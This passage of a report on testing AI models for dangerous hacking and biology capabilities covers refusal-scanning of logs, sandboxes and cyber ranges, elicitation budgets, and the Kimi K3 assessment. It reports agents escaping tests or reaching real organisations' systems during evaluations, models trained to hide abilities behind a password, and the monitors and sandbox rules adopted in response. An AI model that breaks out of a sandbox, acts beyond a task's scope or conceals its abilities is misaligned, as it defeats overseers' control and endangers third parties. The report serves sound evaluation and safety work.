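The researchers demonstrate the steps on Cybench, where a set of scores was unexpectedly low. When they read some of the logs, they found models refusing parts of the task or giving up halfway. A keyword search missed many refusals because the models worded them in different ways. The researchers then wrote a scanner that asked a language model to sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Its labels were 99% accurate on the 400 samples they checked.

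That figure may not apply to other uses. A single researcher wrote the human labels, which was reasonable because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues advise using several people for more subjective judgements and note that scanners can be less reliable when the signs are subtle. They also improved one category after studying the scanner's mistakes, then retested it on the same labels. A stricter check would use new logs, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

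Kirgis and colleagues add that the purpose of a review determines which errors matter most. An official looking for rare and serious incidents should use a scanner that misses as few as possible, because people can quickly dismiss a small number of false alarms. A researcher who wants to know how much a behaviour affects success rates has to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

Log review is useful for commercial benchmarks too. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, the AI company Sierra's test of whether agents can handle simulated airline customers. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a supposedly correct answer that broke the airline's policy. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models passed fewer than 2%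 of the faulty tasks, so a buyer who saw only the original scores would have greatly underestimated all the models.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the logs also showed that customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy, for example by giving a refund it should have denied.

One objection is that AI reviewers make mistakes too, and that the money might be better spent on more tasks or runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a log for one kind of behaviour is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. Their argument is convincing for refusals and broken tools, which leave obvious traces, but less so for a model that hides what it is doing. UK AISI also warns that its current methods may become less effective as models improve.

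CAISI and UK AISI now also share some of the software for this work. Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator. CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it helped shape the tool's features to suit its needs.

### What a shared harness cannot supply

Inspect will run any task, whether or not it represents a step in a real attack. Its library of public tests saves a buyer a lot of work, but an official still has to write tasks that fit a threat model, and often has to keep them secret. UK AISI used its own private tasks for its study of 6,390 logs, and CAISI added private tasks to CVE-Bench. The threat model also affects how testers read the logs. A test full of refusals is faulty if the imagined attacker could easily get past them. Otherwise, the refusals are part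 of the result.

Expert grading is another gap. A scorer can recognise a flag by matching text, but judging whether a laboratory plan would work requires a biologist. A language model can grade many such plans only after experts have graded enough of them to check the model's grades. Dubois and colleagues say that reviews of specialised logs often need experts too.

Testers also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track their use of models, and enough computing power. UK AISI shares its methods for all three, and some of its code, in its *Engineering Playbook*.

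Access to unreleased models is harder to share than Inspect. Anyone can download Inspect and test a model that is already on sale, but only the developer can provide one before release or remove its safeguards. UK AISI got its early access through an agreement with companies at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Even testers with a good relationship with a developer may not see everything. UK AISI had to exclude GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

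## Test environments: from coding containers to cyber ranges

A harness runs a model's commands in a test environment. For a coding benchmark, this is usually a container holding one software project. For a test of attack capability, it may be a cyber range, a simulated network of many computers. The main purpose of the container is to start every attempt from the same state. A range should do that too, but it also has to resemble a real target and prevent a skilled attacker from getting out.

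### A container for a coding task

A container is a set of files and programs that runs separately from the other software on a computer. Testers create it from an image, a saved copy of those files, so containers made from the same image start out identical.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has to repair a program that won't compile. The harness starts a new container, Heron edits the files and compiles the program, and the tests check the result. If Heron deletes a vital file by mistake, the next attempt is unaffected because it gets a new container.

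A label such as "Python 3.12" does not guarantee identical images, because the publisher can release an updated image under the same label. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains how to pin an image by a code that identifies its exact contents. The pinned image does not change, so the container gets no security updates until the tester chooses a newer image.

Terminal-Bench (2026) pinned its container images but still had problems. Tasks could use the internet, and in nine of them something outside the container changed after the benchmark was built. Another eight provided too little computing power or time for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, corrected 28 tasks in all. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the corrections raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents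 but hardly changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). A buyer would therefore have made much the same choice with either version, but a security official relying on the earlier one could have underestimated a model's ability by as much as 12 points.

The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score even when the test environment works properly. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allowances and found that scores differed by six points between the smallest and the largest. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures. Increasing them further helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. Memory and processor limits are therefore test conditions that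 testers should report with the score.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources to find settings that would not affect the results, and gave every task eight hours. It also decided that testers must rerun the models if the agent's environment changes, but can regrade the old answers if only the scoring changes. This rule would suit a dangerous-capability test equally well, since an official who compares Heron with its predecessor needs to know that the server didn't get easier to attack between the two tests.

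### A network to attack

Early tests of hacking ability used containers too. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described the usual capture-the-flag exercise as a handful of Linux containers on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. An attacker in a company's network has to cross from one section to another, deal with several operating systems, follow leads that go nowhere and avoid setting off alarms. UK AISI decided to build ranges from virtual machines, which can reproduce more of these conditions.

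A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. One physical server can run Windows and Linux virtual machines side by side, with firewalls between them. Containers normally share the kernel of the host, the computer they run on. This makes them lighter but riskier because, as METR's *Isolation Levels* points out, code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. An agent that took over a virtual machine's kernel would still have to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host.

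UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These results show that the models could carry out a long attack by themselves, but the network was small and had no active defences, and the models already had access to it when the test began.

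According to the same post, UK AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at a range, to see how far they can get. It allows only 2.5 million on its suite of shorter tasks so that it can compare results over time, though it says this limit understates what models can do.

A realistic test can still start every run from the same state. For *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks with 156 computers, and software that resets them between runs. They tested six AI systems with matched prompts and budgets, as a commercial benchmark would. Some of the networks have working defences and honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. The best system, GPT-5.5 with the coding product Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. Anyone can download the range and repeat the test, but future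 models may train on it.

### Tools, host and network

UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit, published in August 2025, adds sandboxes of different strengths to Inspect. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three choices: which tools the agent has, how well the host is protected, and what the network allows. The table applies these choices to two tests of Heron.

| Choice | Coding task | Cyber range |
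|---|---|---|
| Tools | Command line and text editor | The same, plus standard security tools |
| Host | A container, with a stronger barrier if possible | Virtual machines |
| Network | None, or a few approved sites | The simulated network; internet access only for a stated reason |

A tester who limits Heron's tools may not need many other protections. If Heron only answers questions and cannot run code, there is little it can attack. But some tools run outside the sandbox, such as the web search that several AI developers host on their own servers. METR warns that the sandbox's network rules do not apply to it, so Heron could still search the web after a tester cut off the container from the internet.

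To protect the host, the toolkit offers Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes for larger ones, and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. In all three, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. Testers can weaken this separation by sharing host folders with the sandbox. An agent that can write to a shared folder might alter the settings for the next test, so Inspect blocks writable shared folders unless the tester overrides the block.

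Network access needs a separate decision, because a virtual machine with open internet access protects the host but not anyone else. Inspect turns the network off by default only when it writes the container's configuration itself. A custom configuration replaces that setting, so the container can reach the internet unless the tester turns access off. METR's platform starts every sandbox offline. At its stricter level, a task cannot enable internet access itself, so the person running the evaluation must allow either named sites or the whole internet.

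Stronger isolation can also affect the score. In one of METR's more restrictive set-ups, a loop started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 in a less restrictive one. A model might run out of time in the first set-up but finish the same task in the second. Testers who compare models should use the same isolation for all of them, even if only one seems dangerous enough to need it.

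### Internet access and the number of runs

Results are easiest to reproduce in a closed environment, but real attackers download tools and read about newly discovered flaws. If Heron can't do either, its score may understate the danger. With open internet access, the score may overstate it, because Heron may find the solution to the exercise online, as some models did in CAISI's tests.

One compromise is to limit Heron to a list of approved sites from which it can install software, although the software on those sites may still change. Testers could instead copy the software into the sandbox, which keeps the test closed and stable but can't show whether Heron would find and use a flaw published last week. An official who needs to know that could run all the tasks offline and repeat a few online under close supervision. Once someone has checked the logs for copied solutions, the difference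 between the two results would indicate how much internet access helps.

Containment matters more to the official than to the insurer, because the official tests Heron without its safeguards and asks it to break into computer systems. More capable models also need stronger sandboxes. UK AISI says it accepted the risks of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

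The risk also grows with the number of runs, so the larger samples that give better statistics also make an incident more likely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An earlier section's example of ruling out rare successes needed about 5,800 runs. If each of those runs independently carried the same risk as Anthropic's, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 22%, though the true rate depends heavily on the model and the sandbox.

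### What testers changed after July 2026

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI models had reached Hugging Face's systems during testing. In the same month, agents acted outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 UK AISI runs where internet access was deliberately enabled, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

UK AISI is building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, as it had already done for its other evaluations. Staff must justify internet access instead of treating it as the default. UK AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

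Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it added similar protections. When its new monitor detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out what it asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should:

- run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox that can contact only the model, and verify this before every evaluation
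- first have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, offline and under close human supervision
- confirm that each task is solvable in principle
- state in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. The rules do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so they would not cover an insurer testing Heron as sold.

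Live monitoring has the broadest support. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents involved different failures but all lacked monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called UK AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but also said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

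The new rules can affect what a test measures. If the monitor ends a run or Heron refuses, the official can't tell whether Heron would have succeeded. A prompt that forbids Heron to deceive people excludes attacks that depend on deception, which many criminals use. The official would have to test those attacks separately, perhaps with simulated employees.

### Which parts of a commercial sandbox can be reused

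Testers can reuse most of a coding benchmark's container for dangerous-capability tests, including its pinned image, its resource limits and the practice of starting afresh each time. The best evidence comes from METR, which reports that most of its tasks run unchanged at its stricter level. That level replaces the ordinary container with a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine, and removes the task's control of the network. Testers can often keep a commercial environment and change the barrier and network controls around it.

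The stronger barriers are also general-purpose technology. METR can use virtual machines based on Amazon's cloud system, and the University of Cambridge's guidance for developers describes similar sandboxes for everyday coding agents. PyPI lists a package, *Inspect Sandboxes*, that runs Inspect tests on two commercial cloud services. Before using such a service, an official with secret tasks would have to decide whether to trust the cloud company with them.

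Some tasks stop working after the move. Browsers with a built-in sandbox may fail, and so may older 32-bit programs, which a realistic company network might well contain. METR offers a version that runs those programs but notes that it is weaker in one respect.

Reference solutions are also worth borrowing for dangerous-capability tests. Terminal-Bench includes one with every task to show that the task can be done. Testers now have a second reason to include them, because UK AISI and Anthropic both warn that agents are more likely to act outside the scope of a task when it is impossible.

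Testers should check the default network settings of a commercial sandbox before reusing them. A single container cannot stand in for a company's network, so testers have to build or buy a cyber range for that. The security firm SpecterOps sells ready-made and custom ranges for AI testing, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes UK AISI thanking the firm for helping to design and build AISI's own ranges. A ready-made range would save officials time, provided its computers and defences match those in the threat model.

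## Eliciting the most a model can do: the Kimi K3 assessment

Testers also have to decide how hard to try to make a model succeed. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download. K3 did much worse than the best US models. But the testers don't describe searching for the prompts, scaffold or extra training that would work best for it, and people who download it could search for as long as they liked.

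### What the assessment found

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and change it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are out, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. UK AISI measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones because defenders can use that time to prepare. After testing two earlier open-weight models, it put the lag at four to seven months.

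UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each built around a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack into 16 milestones. The earliest milestones only require the model to reach the faulty code, and the last is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. The model gets the fix that V8's developers wrote, so the test resembles an attack on people who haven't updated their browsers. The second test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network.

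| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

GLM-5.2, also Chinese, had been the best open-weight model at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the US average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's zero from the assessment's charts. K3 could score 32% without completing an exploit because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

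The testers switched off the safeguards around the US models to reduce refusals. K3's own safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So refusals probably explain little of the gap.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable US models had done so in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network.

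The assessment's charts show 95% confidence intervals, but its text doesn't give the figures. K3 completed this network in one of ten attempts, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for its success rate from less than 1% to about 45%. It had no successes on the 41 browser flaws, so the method from an earlier section gives an upper limit of about 7% for its success rate on similar flaws.

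The testers call the assessment preliminary and state several limits:

- They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3.
- They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.
- Besides lacking active defenders, the network did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and it contained a deliberate route to the goal.

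The Kimi K3 assessment allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the network but does not state a token limit for ExploitBench. It also doesn't specify an attacker, so readers have to work out who would have 100 million tokens and access to a company's network.

A second evaluator, the security-testing company Irregular, ran its own copy of the model and reported a similar overall result in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 solved no tasks in a harder suite that uses real targets, and Irregular also found the best closed models clearly ahead.

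### Ways to get more from a model

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Testers have five main methods:

- **Prompts.** They might tell Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to plan an attack before typing any commands.
- **Tools and scaffolds.** They might give Heron a command line, save its notes between steps, or have a second copy of Heron criticise the first one's work.
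- **Computing budget.** They can allow longer attempts, or make more attempts and keep the best answer.
- **Versions without refusals.** The developer can supply a model without its filters or refusal training.
- **Fine-tuning.** They can train Heron further on examples of the task, which changes the weights themselves.

Any customer can use the first three to some extent. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or the developer's help, so publishing the weights gives attackers a method they would otherwise struggle to use.

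A technique that helps one model may harm another. Lee and Brumley tested nine models with a plain scaffold and then with coaching, in which software prompted a model when it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three-quarters of its turns, or tried to stop early. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached at least the middle of the benchmark's five tiers.

| Model | Plain scaffold | With coaching |
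|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 (an earlier Moonshot model) | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |

Gemini's score fell partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. Mythos Preview got slightly further on average but completed fewer full exploits, 16 instead of 18. GPT-5.5 completed its only full exploit in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, rather than in either of these set-ups. Each result combines three runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, testing only with the plain scaffold would have underestimated GPT-5.5, and testing only with coaching would have underestimated Gemini.

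This is why the best score testers find is only a lower bound. Suppose they try five scaffolds on Heron, and the best one succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker with the same resources can copy that scaffold and expect 30% on the same tasks, or find a better one and score higher. The testers can't rule out a better scaffold, because they have no list of all possible scaffolds.

The bound applies only to the test's tasks and to the scaffold's true success rate, which may be lower than the rate the testers observed.

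K3's 32% is therefore an estimated lower bound on what a capable user could get from it on ExploitBench. The gap between K3 and the US models is less certain, because it depends on how close the testers came to each model's best performance. In its earlier comparison, UK AISI acknowledged that it had not optimised its set-up for the open-weight models and had probably underestimated them slightly.

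### Larger computing budgets

The computing budget is the easiest of these methods to vary and measure. Until late 2025, raising it often made little difference in hacking tests because models got stuck early and wasted the extra tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular, which ran its own tests alongside, allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

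Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If Heron succeeds 20% of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gains five points per doubling, it will reach about 42% with 50 million. The next five points will require another 50 million tokens, and the five after that another 100 million.

A government can afford these budgets. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, testing a model five times on each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. The total rises quickly if testers repeat this for every scaffold they try.

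A low token limit can hide an ability completely. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that usually succeed with a larger budget.

The token limit also affects estimates of progress. UK AISI measures how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to still succeed 80% of the time. For the leading models, this length rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

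More computing power doesn't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared typical published budgets with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
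| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

Scores on the two coding benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. UK AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, as a hacker can by running an exploit. In these tests, the models also received an automatic signal when they succeeded. A real attacker would often, but not always, know when an attack had worked.

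The 100-million-token limit in the K3 assessment may have been too low to show the most K3 could do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven earlier models on two cyber ranges, including The Last Ones. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off.

To help testers decide when to stop raising the budget, Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose Heron makes 100 attempts at each of three budgets, and succeeds once at $2 per attempt, 25 times at $10 and 35 times at $50. The cost per success is $200, $40 and about $143, respectively. An attacker who will take money from any victim would choose the $10 budget. One who wants a particular target might pay for the $50 budget because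 it works more often. The official should therefore use the budget with the lowest cost per success to estimate how common attacks might become, but keep raising the budget when the concern is a well-funded attacker.

### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

Luck can make one scaffold look best, as an earlier section showed for attack methods. Suppose testers score Heron on 40 tasks with each of ten scaffolds, and its true success rate is 50% with every scaffold. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or 62%. Testers who reported that score would overstate Heron's ability by about 12 points on average. The overstatement is smaller if the scaffolds tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

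On fresh tasks, the winning scaffold's expected score is 50%. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes the failure to keep tuning and scoring tasks separate as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

1. An exploratory set of 2–5 tasks, which testers study by hand to see how the model behaves.
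2. A tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts, settings and scaffolds.
3. An evaluation set of 20–30%, which they don't look at until they have finished tuning and use only for the final score.

With 200 tasks, testers might use 4 to explore, 146 to tune and 50 for the final score. With ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the same proportions would leave about nine for the final score. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 17 percentage points, more than the exaggeration the split removes. According to the guide, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of tasks in each set usually matters more. Testers with a small benchmark could instead tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for scoring.

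The rule matters for both kinds of test. A buyer would be misled if Heron's developer reported its best score from ten scaffolds and a rival reported its score from the only one it tried. For the official, an inflated score might cause a false alarm or could hide progress. If the testers recorded 62% for an old model whose true rate was 50%, a new model that reached 60% would look slightly worse even though it was better.

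### Choosing an attacker before the test

Testers can't try every scaffold or spend without limit, but they can use the threat model to decide when to stop. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes. The table applies them to two imaginary attackers who want to use Heron to lock a hospital's files.

| Attribute | Lone criminal | Organised group | What it could determine in the test |
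|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can install a published scaffold | Can write scaffolds and fine-tune models | Which elicitation methods to use |
| Prior domain knowledge | A year of programming | Years of hacking experience | How many expert hints to give |
| Organisational capacity | One person | Ten specialists | Which steps people can do instead of Heron |
| Operational infrastructure | A laptop | Servers and stolen passwords | Whether Heron starts outside or inside the network |
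| Financial capacity | $1,000 | $1 million | Tokens and number of attempts |
| Time horizon | One month | One year | How long to spend on tuning |

At $10 a run, the criminal could afford 100 attempts and the group 100,000. If Heron succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the criminal will probably fail and the group will almost certainly succeed. No tester can make 100,000 attempts for each task, so testing what the group could do would require easier tasks or an estimate based on how the chance of success rises with the budget.

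The taxonomy recommends that testers fix the profile before testing, as medical researchers fix their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a developer whose model did well in the group's test could decide afterwards that only the lone criminal was realistic.

Some developers already specify part of a profile. The most specific policy compared in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* is from Magic, which makes coding models. One of its thresholds is whether a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, given three months and $1 million of computing power, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon's and Microsoft's policies describe the attacker's skill but don't specify an amount of time or money.

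Open-weight models make it harder to assume an unskilled attacker. The lone criminal can't fine-tune Heron, but a skilled group could and then post the result online, where the criminal could download it. The test would then have to include fine-tuning even if the threat model covered only amateurs.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It took the role of a well-equipped attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It trained the model on tasks relevant to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag exercises for hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

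The gap was sometimes small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add some biological capability to what was already available, and released it.

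OpenAI's method is still useful, but its comparison with o3 is out of date. Falling short of o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the danger level. The leading closed models of 2026 are far better at hacking, so a model can trail them by a wide margin and still be dangerous. K3 trailed them by a wide margin but still completed a simulated attack on a company.

The K3 assessment reports no fine-tuning. It first appeared four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, so fine-tuning was probably not an option. UK AISI said it intended to test K3 again once the weights were public.

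Fine-tuning might improve K3 considerably. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as US officials have alleged. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about exploits. If this speculative theory is right, K3's weakness may come partly from a gap in its training that someone else could fill. However, fine-tuning K3 would take much more computing power than fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss model, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many.

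The question became more pressing in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish its weights. A low score on an ordinary test would not show whether Moonshot had removed the ability or only suppressed it.

*The Elicitation Game* describes an experiment that shows why the difference matters. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Better prompts worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the most resistant models. Hacking is more like the coding task, so testers should fine-tune K3.1 Pro before relying on Moonshot's change.

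### Can results still be compared?

If testers do whatever works best for each model, the results depend on the testers as well as on the models. One team might get 30% from Heron and another 45%, so a regulator could not fairly hold developers to a limit of 40%. Elicitation can also reverse a ranking. In Lee and Brumley's middle-tier tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 16 flaws to 13 with the plain scaffold, but trailed it by 8 to 22 with coaching. Lee and Brumley treat the plain-scaffold scores as their main result because scores with coaching also depend on how well a model follows instructions.

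The main reply is that testers can standardise the attacker and the budget without standardising the prompt. *FUSE* assumes the same adversary for all 12 models in its main test. This person has general scientific knowledge but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and can use the model only through the developer's service. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve of results. Readers can then see what Heron could do for an attacker with $10 or $1,000.

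Testers still have to choose which resource to hold equal across models. Lee and Brumley limit every model to 300 turns, because limits on cost or time would penalise models whose providers are expensive or slow. But cost and time do constrain attackers. UK AISI estimated that one run of 100 million tokens on its cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A budget of $85 would therefore cover one run with Claude or about 71 with DeepSeek. Prices change quickly, so testers who want to follow progress over several years should limit tokens or turns and also record the cost.

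The reply is weaker for ingenuity, because testers can give every model the same number of days of expert attention but can't ensure that the experts have equally good ideas about each one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* acknowledges that matching budgets doesn't guarantee that a test brings out a model's full ability.

Testers could therefore report two scores, like those of the firm and the official in the section on Inspect. One would come from a standard scaffold and budget, and the other from the testers' best effort for the chosen attacker, with a list of the methods they tried. The second score would mainly require extra computing power and expert time. It should count for more in decisions about whether to publish a model's weights, because publication is irreversible.

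## Measuring help to novices: a laboratory trial and a chemistry benchmark

In a hacking test, the model carries out the attack itself, so testers can watch it succeed or fail. In biology and chemistry, a person usually has to do the laboratory work, and the danger depends on how much better that person does with the model's help. Testers can measure this uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only the web. They can also estimate it from the model's answers to written questions, which is much cheaper. A 2025 trial measured uplift directly in novices who spent eight weeks in a laboratory. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published with CAISSI in October 2026, relies mainly on written questions.

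### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that the groups differ, on average, only in the treatment. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 adults, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

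All participants had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The internet group could use search engines, scientific databases and videos, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The AI group had the same sources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some dangerous requests.

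Participants worked alone on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used safe materials and kept the tasks biologically separate. They gave participants goals but no instructions, along with a list of supplies that included some irrelevant to the tasks. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

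The people who judged the samples and analysed the data were blinded, meaning they did not know which group each sample came from. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. But participants knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The researchers also preregistered the trial, publicly recording the main outcome before participants started and the full analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Preregistration stops researchers from picking whichever outcome looks best afterwards. The team later changed some details, such as lowering the pass mark for the virus task, but they made that change before they could see which group it would favour.

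### The results

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (*P* = 0.759), so this result gives no sign that AI helped.

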